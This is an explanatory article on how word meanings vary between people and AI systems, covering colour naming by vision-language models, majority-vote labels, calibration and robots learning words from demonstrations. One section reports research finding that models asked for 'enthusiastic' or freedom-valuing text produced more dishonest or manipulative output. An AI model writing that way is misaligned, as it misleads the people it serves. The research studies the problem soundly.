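The vessels William Labov used varied in height and width, so the boundary between "cup" and "bowl" can be drawn as a line on a chart of width against height. Suppose, for illustration, that one person calls a vessel a bowl when its width is more than 1.5 times its height, and another only when it is at least twice its height. Both will call a mug 8 cm wide and 8 cm tall a cup, and both will call a cereal dish 15 cm wide and 6 cm tall a bowl. If a vessel is 9 cm wide and 5 cm tall, the first will call it a bowl and the second a cup. This fits the finding that people disagree more about unusual vessels than about typical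 ones.

What a vessel contains and whether it has a handle also affect what people call it, so a robot might need to know whether it held coffee or soup. Kabbach and Herbelot use Labov's results against the philosopher Diego Marconi, who thought that people's knowledge of some words, such as "spoon", is practically identical. By their account Labov didn't test spoons, but "cup" and "bowl" are hardly more specialised words.

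With fish, people disagreed about which features count. In the study by Verheyen and Storms that divided students over hiking and darts, 79% of the students belonged to a group that considered whales more likely than oysters to be fish, while the other 21% considered oysters more likely. Both groups gave weight to living under water, but they differed in how much weight they gave to features such as having a tail, having eyes and being eaten by people. A cook who asks a kitchen robot to put all the fish on ice might be surprised to find the oysters there if they belong to the larger group, or annoyed to find them left out if they belong to the smaller one.

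In Verheyen and Storms's study, a model that used a single ordering of sports for both groups predicted acceptance rates for darts, hiking, chess and billiards that fell between those of the two groups, so it described neither group well. A classifier trained on everyone's pooled labels would have the same problem. Adjusting its cutoff for one user can't fully fix this, because a change that includes darts may also include hiking.

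They warn that their method may divide a continuous range of opinions into separate groups. They also don't know whether the same student would use the same criterion on another occasion. A system that assigned a new user to "the oyster group" after one answer could easily be wrong.

### Picking out the same penguin

If meanings vary this much, it is surprising that conversation works. A common explanation is that children learn through socialisation which concepts go with which words. On this account, a child who calls a sheep a dog soon runs into misunderstandings, and by adulthood everyone's concepts are similar enough for communication. Kabbach and Herbelot doubt that communication requires similar concepts. Adjusting their computer models to rate the similarity of word pairs more as humans do didn't reliably make the models' overall structures more alike. Two speakers could likewise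 agree on everything that comes up in a conversation while organising their concepts differently.

The animal experiments seem to support this. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a whale or a chicken can still pick out the same penguin at a zoo, because they only need "penguin" to fit that animal better than the others in view. The colour game also supports this, because receivers often found the right sample from words they had not used themselves.

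This is a good argument when the listener has to pick one of a few clearly different things and the speaker can see the result. For example, a robot that uses average meanings should do well at fetching a mug from a table that otherwise holds only plates. Conversation also helps because people can correct each other as they go.

Differences begin to matter when the listener has less to go on. Duan and Lupyan had 48 people write three one-word clues for each of 20 words, such as "dog", "rope" and "walk" for a leash. Other participants then guessed the words from the clues. Guessers did slightly better when they judged similarity much as the clue-writer did, but the confidence interval just reached zero, and the effect appeared mainly when both people gave a lot of weight to types and families. They could not ask each other questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about face-to-face talk.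 It is more like typing an instruction to a robot in another room.

Misunderstandings are even harder to correct when the task is counting or sorting. Duan and Lupyan describe earlier work on a survey question about whether someone has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. About half of the respondents counted only puffs they had inhaled. A single puff was enough for 54% to count a cigarette as smoked, while 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. Two people with the same smoking history could thus give different answers, and the survey's designers would see only a yes or a no. Similarly, a robot that has to throw out every "old" newspaper or put every "cup" in one cupboard must decide about each borderline item, and the user may not check the result for weeks.

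Similarity judgements also matter when the robot has to find a substitute. If the shop has no lemons, one user who asks for "something similar" may want limes and another may want a bottle of lemon juice. The robot can't tell from what it sees which kind of similarity a user has in mind, even though it and both users agree on what a lemon is.

Abstract words cause their own problems because nobody can point at what they refer to. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer describes a conference at which groups of six scientists, financiers and policy makers couldn't agree on what "risk" meant. When De Meyer asked about a "conservative" risk estimate, economists took it to mean the worst case and climate scientists the least dramatic one. An assistant asked for a conservative estimate would have to give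 an economist and a climate scientist different numbers.

Telling people about such a difference doesn't always help them allow for it. De Meyer once gave workshop participants a purple lens to stand for the scientists' meaning of "risk" and a yellow one for the economists', and asked them to remember which applied to each speaker. This worked for about half an hour, but two hours later they had forgotten about the two meanings. A computer would easily remember which meaning belongs to which speaker, but it would first have to learn what those meanings are.

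## What pre-trained models mean by colour words and by "enthusiastic"

A *vision-language model* is pre-trained on images and text together and can answer questions about pictures. A designer can use one to find "the yellow block" without building a separate colour classifier, but the model then applies its own boundary between "orange" and "yellow". No programmer chose that boundary and it does not appear in the model's code, so researchers have to find it as they would with a person, by showing the model many colours and recording what it calls them.

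### Six models name colour samples

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models that anyone can download. They first asked the models for a one-word name for each chip in a classic set of 330 colour chips. An earlier study had recorded the names people use for 111 of the chips, all strong and typical examples of a colour. The models matched those names 83% to 100% of the time, but their accuracy on the full set was only 64% to 83%.

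The two scores are based on different standards. For the full set, Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared the answers with two computer models of human colour naming, one of them by Parraga and Akbarinia, so errors in those models could explain some of the drop. The drop is large, though, with GLM4.1V naming all 111 typical chips correctly but scoring 78% on the full set against Parraga and Akbarinia's model. If those 111 names also count as correct under that model, GLM4.1V got about a third of the other 219 chips wrong.

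In the main experiment, each model named each of 957 colour samples 100 times and could use any everyday name. The answers have no accuracy score, but they show which words the models use. All the models shared 21 terms, from "green" and "blue" to "peach" and "maroon", and these made up 67.7% of the answers. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 rarely used other terms. Qwen2.5 and JanusPro did so about half the time, mostly by adding a modifier, as in "light blue".

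A larger vocabulary made the answers less steady. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one sample all 100 times it was asked, while Qwen2.5 had two. Unlike answers from a hundred people, a hundred answers from one model show how much chance affects that model's choice of words. A model that outputs "teal" one time in five is of little use to someone who always calls a cushion teal.

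The models also relied on different features. For the shared colour names, brightness accounted for 31% of the information that Qwen2.5's choices carried about the sample, compared with 13–16% for the other models. This resembles two people using different criteria for the same word. Qwen2.5 also used the 21 shared terms more often for coloured objects (90% of its answers) than for flat samples (55%), so a boundary measured on flat samples may not hold for a mug.

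Better cameras won't remove these differences, because the language part of a model evidently affects what it calls a colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four sizes of one model, all of which processed images in the same way. The share of answers using the common terms fell from 73% in the smallest to 60% in the third, then rose to 79% in the largest.

All six models in the main comparison are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also tested three much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to name eight colour patches under five kinds of light, using only the 11 basic colour terms. Under standard daylight, no model gave the expected name for more than three of the eight patches, and the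 stronger models did no better than the others.

That result is probably less bad than it sounds, because Yue and colleagues computed the expected names from the nearest colour in a reference table instead of asking people to name the patches. Nearly every model missed yellow, purple and brown. Since the models came from several companies, these shared misses may reflect errors in the table. With eight patches and no human answers, the test can't settle whether strong models follow average usage.

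In another of their tests, models used a standard colour chart, common in training data, to estimate how warm or cool the light in a picture was. When random patches replaced the chart, GPT-5.4's average error roughly doubled. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better without the chart, so the effect isn't universal, but a model that scores well on familiar colours can do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### The best single name for a chip

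A model can give a user the wrong colour because its use of colour words differs from average usage. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-4 the numeric codes of 330 colour chips and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15 names. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent choice for 46 chips. Among English speakers given the same list, it was the most frequent choice for only 15 chips. A robot that used "turquoise" as broadly as GPT-4 did would surprise most of its users.

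Better training can reduce this kind of error. GPT-3 scored 0.39 against the human answers, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-4 scored 0.59, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that two sets of colour names divide the chips identically. Two separate groups of people scored about 0.75 against each other. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models that match words to images, and found that carefully selected training data prevented the worst colour errors better than huge unfiltered collections did.

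In other cases it is the user who departs from average usage. Suppose that 60% of people call a certain chip green and 40% call it blue. A model that gives everyone the same answer should say "green", and it will still be wrong for 40% of people. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, writes this minimum error for an item $i$ as

$$e_i^* = 1 - \max_y p_i(y)$$

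where $p_i(y)$ is the share of people who give the item the label $y$. For the chip, the largest share is 0.6, so the minimum error is 0.4. A model can't do better by copying the split. If it says "green" 60% of the time and "blue" the rest, it will match a random person with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

If the model first labels the chip "turquoise", more pooled data can change the label to "green", which helps the majority. After that, any change that helps the people who say "blue" will hurt the larger group who say "green".

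Inoshita estimated this limit for a task in which people label short texts with one of seven emotion categories. The best single label for each text would conflict with 26% to 39% of individual judgements, depending on the statistical method. The range is wide because each text had only three or four labels on average, too few to show reliably how opinions are split. Inoshita's most cautious conclusion is that at least about a third of one public classifier's errors were unavoidable. People probably disagree more about emotions than about colours, so these figures don't apply to the chips.

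The limit applies only to a system that knows nothing about the user. A system that knows this user belongs to the 40% can answer "blue" and be right, as long as the user is consistent.

### What a majority vote removes

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, rarely reveal this problem. As *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains, the people who build datasets have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement as noise. They collect several labels for each item, keep the most common one and discard the rest. A colour chip that 60% of people call green is then recorded the same way as one that everybody calls green.

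A made-up test with ten chips shows the effect. The model gives the most popular name every time.

| Chips | People who use the most popular name | Model's score against majority labels | Model's average match with individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 80% | 2 of 2 | 1.6 of 2 |
| 2 | 60% | 2 of 2 | 1.2 of 2 |
| All 10 | | 100% | 88% |

The model's benchmark score is perfect, but its 88% accuracy with individual users is an average that hides large differences between them. The model is right on all ten chips for someone who always uses the popular name, but on only six for someone who uses another name for all four disputed chips.

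Typical colours such as the 111 chips hide the problem too, just as the clean orange and yellow toy blocks did.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives some evidence against discarding minority labels as careless mistakes. In its data, people had labelled online posts as hateful or merely offensive and marked the words that led to their choice. Among pairs of people who disagreed about the label, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. This looks like a boundary difference, since both people noticed the same evidence but set different cutoffs for "hateful".

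Neither training a model on the full spread of labels nor combining predictions for the separate annotators improved accuracy on these disputed posts. We would expect this if the model has to give a single answer for people who label the same post differently.

Pooling people's labels still makes sense when they are all estimating the same thing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check for whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones. A designer could use it to decide whether to combine the labels or keep them separate.

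### Confident in the usual meaning

A model that gives a single answer would do less harm if its confidence fell whenever people disagreed, because the robot could then ask before acting. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether this happens with eight image classifiers and 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight classifiers gave the same label even though the people were not unanimous.

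The 50.4% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one careless click among 50 people is enough to break unanimity. The correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and human disagreement is more informative. It was only 0.24 to 0.55 across the photographs and a second set of pictures of facial expressions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the classifiers were least certain about the images that divided people most.

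Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers have a similar weakness. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared three small models' scores for students' work with those of human raters. All three models reported lower confidence where the raters disagreed, but Gemini Lite's average fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, while Claude Haiku's fell from 0.909 to 0.833. A robot that asked for help when its confidence was below 0.95 would hardly ever ask if it relied on Gemini Lite.

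Common methods of testing confidence can penalise a model for accurately reflecting human disagreement. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show why checking this against majority labels is a problem. Suppose a model reports exactly 60% for "green" on every chip where people divide 60 to 40. The majority label is always "green", so the test counts the model as right every time. It therefore treats 60% confidence as 40 points too low, and the model would have to report 100% to get a perfect score.

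Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on sentence pairs that each had 100 human labels. A hypothetical model whose predictions exactly matched the split in human labels had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than a real model's 0.14. A standard correction reduced the real model's calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Developers who looked only at calibration error would think they had nearly solved the problem.

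Even a model that reproduced the human split perfectly could not predict which word a particular user would choose. It would give "green" 60% whether the user calls the colour "green" or "blue". A figure that low could at least lead the system to ask the user. If 97% of people say "green", high confidence is justified, but the remaining 3% will get the wrong object without being asked.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found the same pattern in newer language models when a familiar word had an unfamiliar meaning. In one example, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly applied this duty to a similar name that was not on the list.

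In a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. They gave some ordinary words new meanings, kept the usual meanings of others and added some made-up words. The models then answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions.

| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra's errors | DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |
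| Made-up word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |

A redefined word looks normal, so unlike a made-up word, it doesn't show the reader that some information is missing. Asking again didn't help much. On a larger set of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong, and for 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence was no better as a warning. For redefined words, a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

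The models could use a new meaning once they were given it. GPT-6 Astra followed a definition in its instructions on 99.8% of the items in a separate test. On the invented vocabularies, the correct definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%. With explanations it wrote itself, the model reached only 71%, so the missing information had to come from outside it. In real contracts, definitions helped less, correcting 163 errors but turning 83 right answers into wrong ones.

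Language models wrote most of the questions and answers, and some of the answer keys were faulty, so the exact error rates are somewhat uncertain. The new meanings also came from documents and organisations rather than individual people. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because a contract contains its definitions, while the user who wants the mustard block left alone has never written down which shades count as yellow.

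### A list with no word for teal

A model that chooses from a closed list of labels has a further difficulty with anything the list doesn't cover. Many classifiers calculate a score $s_k$ for each label $k$ and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the only labels are "cup", "bowl" and "plate", and an object gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. The classifier will report 67% for "cup", 24% for "bowl" and 9% for "plate". Suppose a gravy boat fits all three labels badly and gets scores of −8, −9 and −10. The probabilities are the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. The robot might put the gravy boat away with the cups, and its confidence would be no lower than for an ordinary cup.

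The colour-matching study by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shows how such a forced choice can produce a default answer. The models ranked 480 coloured squares by how well they matched each of 100 words, and people did a similar task by choosing a square. The models did fairly well with foods and plants, which have typical colours. For some abstract words, many of the models chose the same blue. They could not answer that a word had no particular colour, so a user would see a definite choice even when the model had little basis for it.

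Closed lists also make disagreements harder to measure. In Yue and colleagues' test, a person who normally says "teal" might have had to choose "blue", and the model might have chosen it too. The test would record agreement, but a home robot with only those 11 words would have no label to match a request for the teal cushion.

Designers can add "none of these" to the list, which would help with the gravy boat. But the system would then have to decide how unlike a cup something must be before it stops counting as one, and people would disagree about that too.

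### How "enthusiastic" came to mean "dishonest"

A word like "enthusiastic" in a request for an article describes how the whole text should read, so researchers can't test it as they would a colour word, by showing a model a colour chip and comparing its answer with a person's. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) instead examines how such words change a model's writing, an effect it calls the word's *operational semantics*. Its method, TED, searches for pairs of words whose operational semantics are related in ways that people don't expect.

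It starts with a plain request, such as "write an article about cats", and the same request for an "enthusiastic" article. The model writes the enthusiastic version. TED then goes back to the plain request and calculates how the model's internal numbers for the start of that request would have to change to make the enthusiastic text more likely. In symbols, the result for a word $w$ is

$$v_w = \nabla_x \log p(\text{text written for } w \mid \text{plain request})$$

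where $x$ stands for those internal numbers and $\nabla_x$ gives the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. Averaging over 100 requests leaves a direction that belongs to the word rather than to cats.

TED repeats this for other words and compares their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

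$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert}$$

For example, the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. For Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from Meta, Jones and colleagues counted two words as similar only if their similarity was at least 0.98.

For each word pair the calculation had picked out, three annotators then judged whether asking for one quality should be expected to produce more of the other. A pair counted as a suspected *unexpected side effect* if the model treated the two words as similar but all three annotators found the connection unexpected. TED also looks for the reverse failure, such as when asking for a "thorough" text doesn't make the text more "detailed".

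Finally, Jones and colleagues checked whether the suspected side effects occurred in practice. The model wrote texts with and without the word in the request, and GPT-4 judged which had more of the unexpected quality. GPT-4 judged Llama 3 8B's text more "dishonest" 97% of the time when the request was for an "enthusiastic" text, and more "harmful" 95% of the time when it was for a "playful" one.

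The 97% means that GPT-4 nearly always rated the enthusiastic version as more dishonest than the plain one. The difference could be small, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly every enthusiastic article contained a lie. In one example about the James Webb Space Telescope, the plain article described new findings in general terms, while the enthusiastic one announced water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars as a possible sign of life. Other examples are more debatable. One enthusiastic article told wildlife photographers that animals "don't need your paparazzi vibes", and it counted as more "unpleasant" than the plain version, though many readers would just find it playful.

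GPT-4's judgements largely matched those of people. In a check of 200 comparisons, three annotators agreed with each other on 75%, and GPT-4 gave the same answer on 97% of those. So it is reasonable to trust GPT-4's judgements on clear cases, but less so on texts that readers disagree about.

TED also did much better than a baseline for which Jones and colleagues took pairs of words that people considered unexpected, without checking how the model used them. In the writing task, 17 of 30 sampled TED pairs for Llama 3 (57%) produced the side effect at least 90% of the time, compared with 3 of 30 sampled baseline pairs (10%).

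### When "helpful" is a training instruction

A misunderstood word does more damage when developers use it in training than when it leads to an overexcited article, which a writer can delete. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model revises its own answers to follow written principles and is then trained on the revisions. If the model's meaning of "helpful" includes a quality nobody intended, each round of training could strengthen that quality. Another model that checks the revisions may miss the problem if it uses the word in the same way.

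Jones and colleagues tested the revision step with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, another small open model. The models answered ethical questions and then edited their answers to fit phrases, some from the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. When Mistral edited its answers to support the "value of freedom", the answers became more "manipulative" 85% of the time.

When a language model replaced the human annotators in this editing task, 23% of TED's pairs for Llama 3 produced the side effect at least 90% of the time, compared with none of the baseline pairs. (The paper's introduction gives these figures for the writing task, but the detailed results show that they belong to editing.) With human annotators, the figures were 57% and 7%. Jones and colleagues did not train a model on the edited answers, so their results show a risk at the revision step but not how much of it would survive training.

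A later study, *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found side effects in somewhat newer models. It tested 12 words that researchers often use to set a chatbot's style, including "helpful", "friendly" and "concise". GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B answered the opening messages of conversations with and without each word, and another model judged which reply showed more of each quality. If a word had no effect on a quality, the styled reply should win about half the comparisons. Replies meant to be "concise" won only 26% of the time for expertise and 23% for helpfulness.

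Some of this is probably a real trade-off rather than a misunderstanding, because a shorter reply has less room to show knowledge. The trade-off remained when Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 to be "concise and expert": its replies won 71% of comparisons for expertise, up from 28%, but their win rate for concision fell from 81% to 48%. The researchers did not test "enthusiastic" or check whether replies were honest, so the study doesn't show whether the 97% result would hold for newer models. They also did not ask people which side effects they expected.

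Jones and colleagues did ask people, but their rule that three annotators had to agree limits what the answers can show. If 95% of people find a side effect unexpected, the chance that three random people all say so is 0.95³, or about 86%. If only 60% do, the chance falls to about 22%. The rule is sensible for finding clear failures because it removes most pairs on which people disagree. For the same reason, the study measures how far a model departs from shared expectations but does not measure how individual users differ.

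Those differences could matter a great deal for a word like "enthusiastic". Someone who writes advertisements may expect an enthusiastic text to exaggerate a little, while a scientist may want warm language without exaggeration. If both ask Llama 3 for an enthusiastic article about a telescope, it can't tell from the word alone which kind of text each of them wants.

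## A robot that learned colour and shape words from one person's demonstrations

A system can also learn what a user means by a word by watching what the user handles while saying it. If someone picks up a mustard-coloured block and says "now the orange one", the robot has an example of what that person calls orange. In 2017, Hristov and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh described a system that works this way. It started without any colour or shape words and learned them from *demonstrations*, in which a user performs a task while the system watches.

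Hristov and colleagues wanted an alternative to robots that needed a trained classifier for every word before they met their users. Large neural networks didn't need a separate classifier for each word, but they depended on huge labelled datasets, and the researchers thought it would be hard to collect one that also captured how people differ in their use of words. *Symbol Grounding and Program Induction using Multi-modal instructions*, the abstract for a live demonstration of the system, gives examples of these differences. People may call the same colour turquoise, sky blue, light blue or blue, and building blocks that one person calls small may be medium-sized to another.

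The objection doesn't apply equally to all earlier systems. *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning* (Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2012) also used one classifier for each colour or shape and trained the first few on fully labelled examples, but its system could then add words. The system received sentences such as "here are the yellow ones" along with the objects they described. It tested each unknown word both as another name for an existing concept and as the name of a new one, and further training favoured the reading that fitted the examples better. The sentences came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the learned meanings were probably still close to average usage. The Edinburgh system was meant to learn from the person who would give it instructions.

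### From a sentence to a labelled picture

The user wears glasses that track their gaze, carries out a task at a table and describes each step in one sentence. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, reduces each sentence to an action, a target and a place. "Grab the blue cube" becomes the action "pick", the target words "blue" and "cube", and the place where the blue cube is. Handwritten rules turn "grab", "take" and "get" into "pick", so the verbs are still a fixed vocabulary with some aliases. The system learns only the words that describe the target.

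At this stage "blue" is just a string of letters, and the system has to identify which object the user meant. It does this with GLIDE, a method from *Physical Symbol Grounding and Instance Learning through Demonstration and Eye Tracking* by Penkov, Bordallo and Ramamoorthy. GLIDE relies on people looking at the things they are handling. When people in that study picked up or placed a cube, successive points they looked at were 0.81 cm apart on average, compared with 6.29 cm between actions, when their gaze moved across the table.

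GLIDE uses this difference to cut a recording into stretches. A plan with five actions has four transitions, which makes nine stretches. GLIDE places the cuts at random many times, and scores a set of cuts higher if the small distances fall within actions and the large ones within transitions. It then averages all the sets, giving more weight to those that score higher. This lets it match the points the user looked at during the third action, for example, to the third sentence. It crops a small picture around each point and labels it with the target words, such as "blue" and "cube".

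Penkov and colleagues tested GLIDE by having five people each build a tower of five coloured cubes ten times. GLIDE located 73% of the cubes, which were 6.5 cm wide, to within 10 cm, and learned the right appearance for 71%. Most of the large errors came from noisy eye-tracking data. Penkov and colleagues warn that the method will fail if the user stops to search for something, because their gaze then stops following the plan.

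The eye-tracking glasses recorded 60 readings a second, so collecting 2,000 labelled pictures would take just over half a minute if every reading were usable. But many would show the same few blocks from nearly the same angle, so they would contain much less information than pictures of 2,000 different objects.

### How "blue" comes to mean a colour

The 2017 system measures the red, green and blue levels of the object in each picture and its area in pixels, then scales each of these four features to run from 0 to 1. For each word, it fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to each feature's values across all the pictures with that label. Each distribution has an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the values are spread.

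Some of the labels are wrong, so the system drops measurements more than two standard deviations from the average and fits the curve again. Suppose 20 pictures are labelled "blue". Seventeen show blue objects with a blue level of 0.80, and three show other objects with a blue level of 0.20. The average is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the lower cutoff is about 0.28 and the system drops the three mislabelled pictures.

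This step fails when too many pictures are wrong. If five of the 20 were wrong, the average would be 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the cutoff would fall to 0.13 and all five would stay. In a simple case like this one, the step works only if fewer than a fifth of the pictures show the wrong colour. In Hristov and colleagues' training data, 25% of the pictures were mislabelled, but a picture mislabelled "blue" can still show a blue object by chance. If the mislabelled pictures were an even mix of three colours, only about 17% of the pictures labelled "blue" would show another colour.

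The system then keeps the features that vary little and discards the others. The table below gives invented averages for two words, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Word | Red | Green | Blue | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.25) |
| cube | 0.50 (0.35) | 0.40 (0.30) | 0.40 (0.30) | 0.40 (0.05) |

With a standard deviation limit of 0.10, the system keeps the three colour levels for "blue" and drops area, because the user has called both large and small things blue. For "cube", it keeps only area. It does this without being told which word is about colour.

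To decide whether a word $w$ fits a new object, the system multiplies the heights of the curves for the features that the word has kept:

$$s_w = \prod_{f} \frac{1}{\sigma_{w,f}\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x_f-\mu_{w,f})^2 / 2\sigma_{w,f}^2}$$

Here $x_f$ is the object's measurement on feature $f$. Suppose the new object has colour levels of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.75 and an area of 0.42. Each colour level is one standard deviation from the average for "blue", so the object's score for "blue" is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, of the highest possible. Its area is 0.4 standard deviations from the average for "cube", so its score for "cube" is 92% of the highest possible.

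The system groups words that have kept the same features, such as "blue" and "red", and labels an object with the highest-scoring word in each group. "Blue" and "cube" have kept different features, so an object can be both. If no word in a group reaches a minimum score, the system labels the object "unknown" for that group.

What the system learns depends heavily on which objects the user handles. If every blue block in the demonstration is a cube, the area of the objects called "blue" will vary little too, and the system will learn that blue things are the size of a cube. It might then not classify a large blue bowl as blue.

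The choice of objects also affects where the system puts the boundary between two words. If the words have equally wide curves, the boundary falls halfway between their averages. Suppose the system measured hue, and a user whose own boundary was at 50° handled orange blocks averaging 40° and yellow blocks averaging 58°. The system would put the boundary at 49°, close to the user's own. But if the blocks were a clean orange at 30° and a clean yellow at 60°, it would put the boundary at 45° and call the mustard block yellow, even though it had learned only from this user.

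### Good with colours, poor with shapes

Hristov and colleagues trained the system on six words: "red", "blue" and "yellow" for colours, and "cell", "block" and "cube" for three kinds of construction brick. The training set had about 2,000 pictures, each labelled with one colour word and one shape word. They mislabelled 25% of the pictures to match GLIDE's error rate. Some test objects resembled the training bricks, some differed slightly, and some had colours or shapes unlike anything in training.

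The system recognised 93% of the colours but only 56% of the shapes. The colour figure includes 13 of the 14 unfamiliar colours, which the system correctly labelled "unknown". The published colour counts add up to 53 objects, although the text mentions 48.

| Actual shape | Objects shown | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 9 | 8 | "block" once |
| Block | 8 | 7 | "cell" once |
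| Cube | 11 | 8 | "block" three times |
| Unfamiliar shape | 20 | 4 (as "unknown") | "cube" six times, "cell" and "block" five times each |

The 56% combines the results for familiar and unfamiliar shapes. The system was right about 23 of the 28 familiar shapes (82%), but it gave 16 of the 20 unfamiliar ones a name it had learned. For example, it labelled a rubber duck a cell and an arrow a cube.

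The duck and the cell took up about the same area in the picture, and area was the only measure of shape the system had. A rule based only on area can't reliably distinguish objects of about the same size, so more pictures of cells wouldn't have helped.

The three kinds of brick differed enough in size for area to tell most of them apart, so the system learned "cube" as something of about a certain area. Its score of 82% on familiar shapes therefore doesn't show that it had learned what a cube is. The user presumably judged by shape, but a demonstration with only those bricks would rarely reveal this criterion difference. A larger cube would, and so might a camera closer to the table, because the same cube would then cover more pixels.

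"Squidgy" is harder to learn. The abstract for the live demonstration gives it as an example of a word that a person could teach the system, but again mentions only colour and area as features. If the only soft objects on the table were green, the system could learn that "squidgy" means a shade of green. Current vision-language models have much richer features, but these also come from pictures, which show softness only indirectly.

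Hristov and colleagues suggest measuring a wider range of features. That would help with the duck, but each added feature might also vary little by chance. If ten irrelevant features each have an independent one in ten chance of varying little in a short demonstration, the chance that at least one becomes part of a word's meaning is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The user would have to demonstrate with more varied objects to rule these features out.

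### A network that finds its own features

The group's next system learned its features from the pictures. In *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018) trained a neural network to compress each 100 × 100-pixel colour picture into four numbers. They trained a second network to redraw the picture from those numbers, which is possible only if the numbers record what matters most about how it looks.

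Compression alone doesn't ensure that any of the four numbers corresponds to a word. The user's words are therefore divided into groups, such as "red" and "blue" for colour and "small" and "big" for size, and each group is assigned its own number. The system has to predict the colour word from the first number alone and the size word from the second alone. The other two numbers can encode things the user has no words for, such as the object's position. The 2017 system had learned which words belonged together, but the new one needed the groups in advance.

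Training minimises a *loss*, a total penalty with three parts:

$$L = \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;+\; \gamma \sum_i H(z_i w_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $z$ stands for the four numbers. The first part is large when the network's numbers are spread far from a standard bell curve centred on zero, which limits the range they use. The second part is large when the redrawn picture differs from the original. In the third part, $y_i$ is the user's word from group $i$, and $w_i$ holds the weights of a simple classifier whose only input is $z_i$. This part is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the user's word.

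The factors $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. Hristov and colleagues used 1, 30 and 10,000 for computer-drawn pictures, which kept the three parts similar in size so that none outweighed the others.

Only the third part needs labels, so the network can also learn from pictures of objects that the user never mentioned. The second part encourages it to give similar numbers to things that look alike. Learning from these pictures is useful because the user doesn't name most of what the camera sees in a demonstration.

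### Room for "unknown" between two words

After training, the system fits a bell curve to each word along the number line for its group. Between each pair of neighbouring words, it adds an "unknown" curve whose centre and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. It then gives a new object the label of the nearest curve, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose "blue" is centred at −2 and "red" at 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The "unknown" curve is then centred at 0 with the same standard deviation. An object at −1.2 is 1.6 standard deviations from "blue" and 2.4 from "unknown", so the system calls it blue. An object at −0.8 is closer to "unknown", so the system uses neither colour word. The dividing lines are at −1 and 1, which means "unknown" covers half the distance between the centres of "blue" and "red".

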